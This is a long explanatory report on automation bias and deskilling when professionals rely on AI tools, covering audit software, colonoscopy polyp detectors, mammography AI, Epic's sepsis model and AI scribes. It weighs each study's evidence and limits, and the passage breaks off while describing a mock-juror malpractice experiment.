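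In an experiment by Seow (2011), people looked for weaknesses in a company's internal controls, the procedures that prevent fraud and error. One group had to work through a fixed on-screen list of controls, while another saw a similar list but could write down strengths and weaknesses freely. Although the fixed list contained nothing false, the people who used it were more likely to miss weaknesses it did not mention, which is automation bias in the form of omission.

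Two studies measured how well people performed without assistance. McCall and colleagues (2008) had some management accountants learn from a searchable computer system and others from printed material. The system users did better while they had the system, but when both groups took a test without any materials several weeks later, the system users remembered less and performed worse. Dowling and colleagues (2008) asked auditors a few years into their careers to identify risks by hand. Those from firms whose software tightly controlled each step did significantly worse than those from firms with looser software.

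These are among the best tests of never-skilling in any profession, though neither is conclusive. The first lasted only weeks. The second compared people who had chosen, and been chosen by, different firms, which may also have trained them differently. Junior auditors' own opinions conflict. In one study they thought the software made them better auditors than their predecessors, but in another they admitted they did not really know what they were doing when they completed automated tasks.

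There is much less evidence that experienced people lose skill. Sutton and colleagues rely heavily on AccComp for this evidence, so the theory and the case study do not independently confirm each other. Two of the three reviewers also developed the theory. Sutton and colleagues concede that the proposition about a whole profession's knowledge is even harder to test than the one about individual skill.

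The AccComp case also reveals a gap in the original theory, which predicted that experts would benefit from a well-matched system. Sue was an expert, but she stopped thinking about the work. The 2022 version accounts for this by proposing that experts who can opt out of a decision will gradually stop taking part and come to resemble novices.

### What audit firms measure

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, has asked whether firms know how their automated tools affect the quality of their work. Its *Thematic Review* (2025) examined the six largest audit firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC), using evidence gathered mostly in 2024. All six had processes for testing a tool before releasing it. After release, they mainly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage software licences. The FRC found "no formal monitoring"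 to quantify the tools' effect on audit quality.

Some of these tools already used machine learning to pick out unusual transactions. The firms acknowledged that their approval processes might not cover the added risks of AI, and were planning changes.

KPMG UK's head of audit quality, Emily Jefferis, called AI's effect on quality "a subjective matter" in Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality* (2025), but said the firm carefully monitored adoption and was close to giving every auditor AI. Audit quality is hard to measure because a false figure that an auditor misses may never be discovered. Adoption figures can't fill that gap, since they measure reliance on AI, and AccComp's problems began with reliance on its software.

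The FRC has since asked more of firms in its March 2026 guidance on generative AI and on AI agents, which carry out several steps of a task on their own. According to a summary by the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026), audit firms should keep monitoring such tools for unexpected behaviour and assess any impact on audit quality. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* (2026) lists staff education and human review among the safeguards, but leaves the extent of each to professional judgement. One critic quoted in ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC guidance on generative and agentic AI* was disappointed that the guidance covers automation bias in only one paragraph, on page 35.

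The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) reports that quality is broadly stable, with sustained improvement among the largest firms. Inspectors still find problems where auditors must use significant judgement and challenge a company's figures, such as its asset valuations. Auditors who relied too much on software might well fail there first, but these are also the hardest parts of an audit for anyone. Stable results could mean that the tools make little difference, or that better tools are making up for weaker auditors.

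Auditors are still responsible for catching the errors. ICAS's *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies*, from the Scottish accountants' professional body, stresses that ultimate responsibility "always rests with the human auditor". To test whether auditors can meet that responsibility, a firm could give teams old audits they have not seen, with known errors in the accounts. Some teams would work with the usual tool, some without it, and some with a version altered to miss a few of the errors. The second group's results would show how well auditors do unaided, and the third group's would show how often they catch what the tool misses.

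## AI that finds lesions in colonoscopy and breast screening

Medical researchers have already run tests much like these. In colonoscopy they have measured how well doctors work when the AI is off, and in breast screening they have shown radiologists AI suggestions that were deliberately wrong. In both fields, doctors search images for small abnormalities that are or could become cancer, and the AI points to places that look suspicious.

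### A box around a possible polyp

During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a camera on a flexible tube through the large bowel and inspects the lining on the way out. The main aim is to find and remove *adenomas*, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer over several years. Endoscopists miss about a quarter of them, according to *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025).

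The software examines the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The endoscopist decides whether it is a polyp and whether to remove it. Endoscopists have handed over only part of the search for polyps, because the software can't find one that the camera never shows. They still have to clean the lining and look behind its folds.

Endoscopists also had a standard measure of their performance before AI arrived, whereas auditors have no comparable figure. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and European and American societies set a minimum of 25%. Spadaccini and colleagues cite a study of 136 gastroenterologists whose rates ranged from 7.4% to 52.5%. Each additional percentage point was associated with a 3% lower risk that the patient later developed cancer.

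Across 44 randomised trials, AI raised the average adenoma detection rate in colonoscopy from 36.7% to 44.7%. Many of the extra adenomas were tiny ones that seldom become cancer. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (Saridakis, Mavroudis and Souglakos, 2026) reports that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI leads to fewer colorectal cancers or deaths.

### Four Polish centres, before and after

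Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres in about the three months before and after the centres introduced AI in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial in which the AI came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so the researchers could study unassisted procedures by doctors who were using AI on other days. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the AI was introduced, to give doctors time to get used to it.

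The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 unassisted procedures before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 unassisted procedures afterwards. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower in the later period (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53–0.89).

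This would be very fast for skill erosion in doctors with decades of practice, but attention could change more quickly. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the endoscopists became less motivated and focused when they worked without AI, and they cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less while the AI was on. A doctor used to waiting for the AI to draw a box around a lesion may search less thoroughly when the AI is off.

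There are other explanations. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, against 795 in the first. Busy doctors may withdraw the camera faster, but the study had no record of withdrawal times. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this omission important. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas.

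The procedures with AI make these explanations harder to dismiss. In those, the endoscopists found adenomas 25.3% of the time, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. In an earlier trial, the same device had raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken 28.4% to roughly 34%. Perhaps the doctors' own searching had weakened so much that the AI could not make up for it. Or perhaps something about the patients or the workload lowered detection throughout the second period, whether the AI was on or off. The study can't separate the two.

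The fall was also uneven. Judging by the study's figures, about two-thirds of it came from the five women among the 19 endoscopists, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest at the start. Doctors who have had an unusually good three months tend to do worse in the next three whatever tools they use, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the result.

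Yuichi Mori, the study's senior author, also argued in The ASCO Post that if using AI weakens doctors' unassisted work, earlier trials may have exaggerated its benefit by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse. In the Polish study, AI seems to add about three percentage points compared with unassisted work in the second period, but nothing compared with the first. Zhou replied that judging this requires checking, trial by trial, whether the doctors in the comparison group had been using AI.

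### Taking the AI away in Norway

Mori also worked on a Norwegian trial that tested for the same effect and did not find it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and aimed to do at least 100 procedures in each phase. Before the trial, six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven between 100 and 1,000.

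The experienced group's results can be set beside the Polish ones:

| | Poland | Norway, experienced group |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19 | 6 |
| Design | Records from before and after AI arrived | Planned trial with three phases |
| What counted as a success | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, sized by eye |
| AI during the last measurement | Still on, on other days | Removed |
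| Success rate before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% |
| Without AI, afterwards | 22.4% | 27.2% |
| Odds ratio, unassisted after against before | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

The two confidence intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, so the trials do not necessarily contradict each other. For example, a true odds ratio of 0.8, which would lower a success rate of 28% to about 24%, fits both. If the true effect were the same in both countries, the chance of a gap at least this wide would be about 7%, based on a rough test on the published figures. The Norwegian trial had a good chance of detecting a fall of six percentage points among its experienced doctors, but would probably have missed a fall of three.

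If the difference is real, the timing may explain it. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade after doctors stop using AI. That would reassure a hospital planning to abandon the software, but not one whose software fails unexpectedly, because its doctors would be in the same position as the Polish ones.

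The outcome measure could matter too. If endoscopists who are used to AI overlook mainly tiny polyps, a count of polyps of at least 5 mm would hardly change. This is consistent with the Polish data, in which the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall. But advanced adenomas were rare, so the study could easily have missed a moderate change.

The experienced doctors in Norway may also have relied little on the AI to begin with. It did not measurably help them even when it was on. Pedersen and colleagues mention that such doctors may be unenthusiastic about software meant to improve their performance, and that some endoscopists find its sound signal disturbing. Doctors who pay little attention to the AI's boxes would be little affected by losing them. If so, the Norwegian result shows that experienced doctors can use AI for months without coming to depend on it, but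 it does not show what happens to those who do.

Other experts have gained as little from AI assistance. Zhou's unit at Stanford tried the same software for three months and did not continue using it. The unit found adenomas in 40.1% of procedures with the software and 41.8% without it. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds* reports no significant gain at expert centres among patients with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of bowel cancer.

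### Three years in a Japanese hospital

A Japanese study is closer to the Polish situation, because its AI stayed in use throughout. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a centre that had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. They matched 2,356 colonoscopies with AI to 2,356 without it, all done between 2021 and 2023. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of endoscopists as 53.

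Detection did not decline in the rooms without AI. Doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% kept improving there, and those who had started lower showed no significant change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the study covered a single centre and that some of its authors had developed the software. The editorial misdescribes the Polish study as finding a fall after AI was withdrawn, especially among less experienced endoscopists. The Polish doctors were all highly experienced and still had AI on other days.

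Three years is long enough to answer the complaint that the Polish study was too short. But doctors normally learn over three years, as Pedersen and colleagues point out, so ordinary improvement could hide a loss caused by AI. The study would need a group of similar doctors who never used AI to show how much doctors improve without it.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a letter published in February 2026, reports from the same data that doctors in the rooms without AI found significantly more large adenomas, and invasive cancers at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that the boxes draw doctors' attention to trivial polyps and away from dangerous ones. That would be a failure of oversight while the AI is running, and it could affect even doctors who have lost no skill. But the study did not assign patients at random, and Zhou cites 22 pooled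 randomised trials in which doctors found advanced growths slightly more often with AI (12.7% of patients) than without it (11.5%).

Attention may also decline over a day. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* analysed 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal by their order in the doctor's day. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 49.9% of their first three procedures and 39.9% of later ones. Without AI, the rate stayed at about 40% all day. The AI's advantage disappeared after the third procedure, possibly because doctors had grown tired of its alerts.

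Those alerts keep endoscopists from forgetting about the software entirely. AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a survey of 124 endoscopists in the American veterans' health system. AI was already routine for about three-quarters of them, who used it in more than 80% of their screening and follow-up colonoscopies. Half thought it gave too many false alarms, and a quarter worried about relying on it too much. A version with fewer alerts would be more pleasant to use, but also easier to forget about.

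### Doctors who learn with the boxes on

The less experienced Norwegians did benefit from AI. Their success rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while it was on (odds ratio 1.43, 1.11–1.84). When it was removed, the rate was 36.3%, but after adjustment for differences between patients this was no better than their original rate (1.03, 0.79–1.34). The AI apparently helped them find polyps while they used it, but neither improved nor did lasting harm to their ability to find them without it.

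This trial is the nearest thing to a test of never-skilling in colonoscopy, but it is a weak one. Three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. All seven had done at least 100 colonoscopies before first using the AI, so the trial can't show what would happen to a trainee who had it from the first day. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (2025) warns that such trainees may miss the difficult decisions that teach doctors to trust their own judgement. An editorial quoted in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* adds that AI could hide a trainee's lack of skill until somebody takes the AI away. A supervisor who sees only a healthy detection rate would not know how much of it was due to the trainee's skill and how much to the AI.

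### What the Swedish breast screening trial measured

The best evidence that AI improves screening comes from mammography (breast X-rays). In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each woman's images. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) compared this with having software score each examination for risk first. One radiologist then read the low-risk examinations and two read the high-risk ones, aided by the software's marks.

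*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) brings together the trial's three published analyses. Among 105,934 women, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Because the extra cancers could have been harmless while dangerous ones were missed, the researchers counted *interval cancers*, which are found between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, so the AI group did no worse. Radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

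These are large benefits, and no study of lost skill in radiology is nearly as large or as good as the MASAI trial. But the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm, or how well the radiologists read mammograms without AI over time.

That last omission matters because cutting reading by 44% cuts radiologists' practice by the same amount. Some may keep their skill on the remaining readings, since every examination still gets at least one human reader. But the trial tested AI together with radiologists who presumably learned the work under the old system, so it can't show how the same software would perform with radiologists who had read half as many mammograms, all with a risk score attached. A screening programme could measure how well its radiologists read without the software, at little cost, by hiding the output on a small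 random sample of examinations every year. It would have to keep a second reader for those women, and later diagnoses would show which cancers the radiologists had missed.

### Radiologists who followed bad advice

Low interval-cancer rates do not show how radiologists respond when the software is wrong. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, and told them that an AI system had suggested a category for each, though the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

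Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was correct. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 19.8% correctly, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the very experienced 45.5%. The least experienced were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that rated an image as more suspicious than it was.

The sizes of these falls should be interpreted with caution. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how the radiologists would have rated the same images without one. Some of the images may have been hard, and in the ECG experiments, residents sometimes gave the computer's wrong answer without having seen it. The mammography system was also wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, and a rating that is off by one category does not always mean a missed cancer. Sánchez treats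 such simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses rather than proof.

Even so, difficult images can't easily explain the differences between the groups, since all the groups did equally well when the suggestions were right. Experience seems to have partly protected radiologists against wrong suggestions. But the very experienced radiologists built up most of their skill before the AI arrived, like the former manual operators in Bainbridge's control rooms. Twenty years of reading mammograms with AI may not protect their successors as well.

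### A skill that nobody needs

Perhaps doctors should let some of these skills go. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen and repair it if something went wrong. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) reports that 15 or 20 years later, Chehade finds that they "don't need to open the belly", because surgeons have learned to deal with many of the complications through the keyhole. Pharmacists similarly forgot how to make tablets, and patients were probably better off for it.

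Some early figures from colonoscopy favour this view. HMP Global Learning Network reports a conference study by Butt and colleagues in which 0.11% of patients in the AI era developed bowel cancer between six and 36 months after a colonoscopy, compared with 0.21% before. If AI caused this drop, an endoscopist's unassisted detection rate would seem a minor concern. But other things changed between the two eras, and the study's records look incomplete. They show advanced adenomas in fewer than one patient in 500, while doctors in the randomised trials found advanced growths in more than one in ten.

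The comparison with surgery fails for a different reason. Surgeons could give up open surgery once they had a better way to operate, but endoscopists also check the software by finding polyps themselves. When the software marks a fold of healthy tissue, the doctor can look at the spot and, if still unsure, send a sample to a pathologist. When it misses a real polyp, nothing prompts anyone to look, and only a person who is searching the whole image will notice. Judging a marked spot and searching an unmarked image are different skills, and the objection is much stronger for the first.

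The value of an endoscopist's own searching depends on how much the software misses. As an invented example, suppose the software leaves 10 of every 100 visible adenomas unmarked. An endoscopist who spots half of those misses five, and one who has stopped searching and spots only a tenth misses nine. If better software leaves only two unmarked, the same decline in the endoscopist leads to less than one extra missed adenoma per 100. The objection therefore gets stronger as AI improves, provided that the AI works equally well on everyone.

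Doctors using current AI systems still miss some adenomas. In trials where patients had two colonoscopies in a row, they missed 16.1%, compared with 35.3% for doctors without AI. Spadaccini and colleagues think the software does worst on flat and serrated growths because its training data contained too few examples. Doctors also find these growths hard to see, so to be useful alongside the software, an endoscopist needs to be better at searching than the average one is now.

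Another reply, from the physicians Parsons and Rodman, is that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but doctors must remain accountable for treatment because they weigh each patient's circumstances and own the outcome (summarised in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026)). This is a good account of what patients want from a doctor, but it is weaker as a safeguard. A doctor who can't tell whether the diagnosis is right would be responsible for the consequences of a mistake that wasn't theirs, which is close to Elish's moral crumple zone.

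### What the professions have done about it

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy warned about deskilling in its 2019 guidelines, before there was any direct evidence of it in colonoscopy. It has since published a curriculum for using AI safely and effectively. Pedersen and colleagues note that the curriculum also covers the opposite problem of doctors who dislike the software too much to use it well. In the United States, the American Gastroenterological Association's 2025 guideline made no recommendation on using AI to find polyps, because the evidence on cancer and deaths was so uncertain. Endoscopy units can still decline to use the software, as Stanford's did.

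Teaching doctors about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by a model's wrong advice. A more direct approach is to ask doctors to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. The Association of American Medical Colleges reports on guidance that tells students to think first and check the AI second. That suits a written diagnosis, but an endoscopist can't easily do it when the AI draws boxes on the live picture within moments of a polyp appearing.

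Spadaccini and colleagues propose regular sessions with the AI switched off. These would give endoscopists practice and make the detection rate a measure of the doctor's own performance again. Stanford's unit tracks each endoscopist's detection rates and withdrawal times and helps those who fall behind. Once the AI is always on, such a programme measures the doctor and the software together, so the score becomes as ambiguous as the correction rate for ECGs.

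Sessions with the AI switched off would need to be frequent to show how well any one doctor performs. Over 250 unassisted colonoscopies, a doctor whose true detection rate is 30% could easily score anywhere from 24% to 36% by chance. A large unit could pool its doctors' results to see whether the group was getting worse. For individuals, a better test would be to review recorded examinations containing known polyps, like a pilot's check in a simulator, although this would not test how well they handle the camera.

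Some hospitals are adopting safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement, according to *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026). Banner Health, an American hospital group, reviews every AI tool before it reaches trainees, Dyrda (2026) reports in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*. These precautions are sensible, but none has yet been shown to work. "There is no established solution against deskilling right now," Mori told Scientific American. At the meeting Tanner covered, Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, said that hospitals first have to decide which skills they need to retain.

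In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would soon displace radiologists. Ten years later, "we are lacking radiologists more than ever," said Theo Zanos, who heads health AI at Northwell Health in New York, at the same meeting. Radiologists have kept their jobs and their jurisdiction over the reading of scans, but demand for them is little evidence of how well they can catch a machine's errors. The shortage may even make the checking worse, because a hospital that can't fill its posts has a strong reason to let software replace the second reader, and its remaining radiologists have little time to practise without the software.

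## AI inside the electronic health record and who answers for its errors

An endoscopy unit that dislikes its polyp detector can stop using it, as Stanford's did. Clinicians have less say over AI built into the electronic health record, the software that holds a hospital's patient notes, test results and prescriptions. Managers choose the record system, and its vendor supplies new features. A nurse may first learn of a prediction tool when an alert appears on the screen. If the tool is wrong, responsibility could fall on the vendor that built it, the managers who turned it on, or the nurse and doctor who were looking after the patient.

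### An alarm for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment can save the patient. In 2018 the American company Epic Systems, a large vendor of record systems, released a model that used data already in the record to score each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Hospitals could have it alert staff when the score passed a threshold. The formula was proprietary. Hundreds of hospitals installed the model, and according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, it reached more than half of the hospitals in the United States.

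A major outside test of the model came only in 2021, when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* compared its scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. The area under the curve was 0.63, much lower than the figure Epic had reported. This measure is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is perfect.

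The Epic Sepsis Model raised alerts on 18% of patients at a threshold within Epic's recommended range but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Sepsis occurred in 7% of stays, or about 70 in every 1,000. For every 1,000 stays, the model therefore flagged about 23 patients with sepsis, most of whom clinicians had already spotted, and about 157 patients without it.

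Staff could notice the false alarms, but they received no alert about the other 47 patients. To find out how many cases the model missed, somebody had to match thousands of old scores with later diagnoses. Sánchez similarly distinguishes contradictions that clinicians can recognise at the bedside from a model's poor performance across a group of patients, which routine use did not reveal here. An experienced doctor with plenty of time could have caught a missed case of sepsis by examining the patient, but could not have worked out from a few patients that the model missed two in three.

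Epic disputed the result, partly over what counts as sepsis. One of the Michigan researchers said that Epic wasn't wrong in its own analysis but had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Results also varied between hospitals, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of this first version. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, so a manager could not safely assume that a good result at another hospital would apply to their own.

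### The second version

The 2021 figures describe a model that Epic replaced in 2022 with a second version, which uses a different statistical method and which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures, and the new version performed better than the old one at every site.

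False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. To catch one case that would begin within the next 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts, or silence some of them. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a doctor who moved between them could easily misread a patient's score.

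The test is also partly circular. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both, so the model may look more accurate than it is. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which makes a large distortion less likely. They didn't examine whether the model saves lives or whether staff had become worse at recognising sepsis without it.

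The ideal test would have run both versions silently, with no alerts, and compared them. Wong and colleagues could not do this because the hospitals were "dependent on these models for clinical care". The first version had by then failed several outside tests, yet these hospitals used it for live alerts until they installed the second. The alarm had become infrastructure even though it was often wrong and staff could hardly avoid noticing it.

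Outside scrutiny worked here, but slowly. Researchers with access to a hospital's records found the fault, and Epic rebuilt the model. Getting the new version onto the wards then depended on managers, since clinicians could not install it themselves, however well they knew the research. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 health care organisations, representing 731 hospitals, used the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

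### Software that writes the note

*AI scribes* give clinicians more choice. A scribe records the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts a visit note, which the clinician edits and signs. Their use has spread fast. *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) reports that one American health system used scribes in more than 2.5 million visits in a single year.

Hospitals buy AI scribes mainly to save doctors time and reduce burnout. A trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to their usual practice. Time spent on notes fell 9.5% with Nabla relative to the control group, but did not fall significantly with Microsoft's DAX. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, time per note fell by 41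 seconds with Nabla and 18 seconds in the control group. Physicians used the scribes in only about 30% of visits, so the scribes may have saved more time on the notes they drafted than these averages. Physicians assigned to either scribe also reported somewhat less exhaustion.

Another randomised trial found a bigger saving, about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day, with no loss of note quality (Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*). *Beyond Time Saved*, a review of the wider evidence, concludes that the reduction in workload is probably real but varies a good deal, and that most of the studies are weak. It also cites a study in which clinicians with scribes saw slightly more patients each week. That helps patients who are waiting, but it takes time the clinicians could have spent reading the drafts.

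Physicians need to read the notes that AI drafts for them. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2024 pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which physicians checked 356 drafts from their own clinics. Of these drafts, 18% left out something the physician would have included, 11.5% contained something the software had made up, and 5.3% had an error that the physician thought could cause serious harm if uncorrected. One draft included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and another wrongly recorded that the patient had diabetes. These early figures come from volunteers and exclude any errors the physicians overlooked.

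Some errors are easy to spot. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Dutch-speaking cardiologists describe a scribe that turned the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient was having no fun. Omissions are harder to notice, according to *For the record*, a review of the technology, because the clinician has to remember something that isn't on the screen. Omissions were also the most common kind of error at Davis.

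### A record and a way of thinking

The next doctor reads a clinical note to learn what happened, and insurers and courts use it too. To write the note, a doctor also has to decide what matters, put the patient's story in order and justify a diagnosis. Raka and colleagues argue that medical trainees have learned much of their clinical reasoning by writing notes, and that editing a fluent draft doesn't demand the same effort. They cite memory experiments in which people learned information better by producing it themselves than by only reviewing it.

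An AI-drafted note can get every fact right and still misrepresent the clinician's reasoning. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), one clinician interviewed complained of saying "possibly this" and finding it written "as if it's definitive". Another doctor who reads that note may stop looking for other causes. Specialists said the drafts often left out how they had weighed one diagnosis against another. Some clinicians put the uncertainty back partly to protect themselves, for example by writing "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling it out.

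Many clinicians evidently think about what they are signing. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), when clinicians replaced part of a draft, they added uncertainty more often than they removed it. A clinician who adds "likely" to a diagnosis has compared the draft with an independent judgement. But these clinicians presumably learned to reason before they had AI scribes, so the study can't show whether someone who has only ever edited drafts would notice missing uncertainty.

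Trainees most need practice writing notes, but they may also have the strongest reason to let AI scribes do it. Raka and colleagues cite research at five academic health centres in which clinicians who adopted scribes spent an average of 13 fewer minutes in the record system per eight scheduled hours, while resident physicians spent 94 fewer. Nobody has measured whether this leads to never-skilling. Raka and colleagues propose that trainees start using scribes only once they can write a sound note alone, and that they still write some notes with the AI off after that. In May 2026, they reviewed the 25 American medical schools with the most federal research funding and found no curriculum that explicitly covered scribes.

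### Reading before signing

Editing statistics are the easiest evidence to collect on how carefully clinicians check the drafts, and they show that clinicians read at least some drafts before signing. At Davis, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of drafts untouched. One physician changed 1.9% of the words on average and another 69.3%. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026), 28 clinicians, or 13.5% of the total, changed their drafts so heavily that they had probably restructured them.

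These figures have the same weakness as the correction rate for ECGs. At Davis, physicians found no errors in about two-thirds of the drafts they assessed, so many of the unedited drafts may have needed no changes. A heavily edited note can still contain a wrong dose if the clinician was editing for style. Raka and colleagues conclude that the published research doesn't show whether clinicians catch errors in AI-drafted notes.

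In the closest experiment, which used a related kind of draft, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-drafted reply, and planted errors in four of the replies (PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, and they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits, according to the medical reference service epocrates. All but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error (Medical Economics). Three-quarters of the physicians had said they found the drafts safe.

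The physicians in that simulation had never met the patients, whereas a doctor who reads a scribe's draft was at the visit and can check the draft against a fresh memory of it. Doctors in real clinics can also ignore drafted replies. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that health professionals in a New York health system used only 19.4% of them.

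Review can be much more effective than it was in Biro's experiment. *For the record* cites research on notes made with speech recognition, an older technology, in which human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The number of errors left in signed notes depends heavily on which result is closer to what happens with scribes. Suppose a health system produces 2.5 million drafts a year, and 5.3% contain a serious error, as at Davis. If clinicians catch 30% of the errors, about what Biro's physicians managed, they will sign about 93,000 notes a year that still contain a serious error, compared with about 16,000 if they do as well as the speech-recognition reviewers.

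Careful reading also uses up the time the scribe saves. In simulations cited by the same review, clinicians averaged 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. The UCLA physicians with Nabla averaged under four minutes per note, including notes they wrote without the scribe. The two settings differ too much for a strict comparison, but a hospital that expects both large time savings and thorough checks should find out whether it is getting both.

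### What mock jurors make of it

When an error harms a patient, American juries often decide whether the doctor acted reasonably. Few such cases involving AI are available to study, because most malpractice claims settle privately and the rest take years. Researchers have therefore asked members of the public to judge invented cases.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how 2,000 US adults judged a doctor's decision to accept or reject AI advice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. In the scenario, a hospital's AI system recommends either a standard or an unusual dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian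 cancer. Her doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

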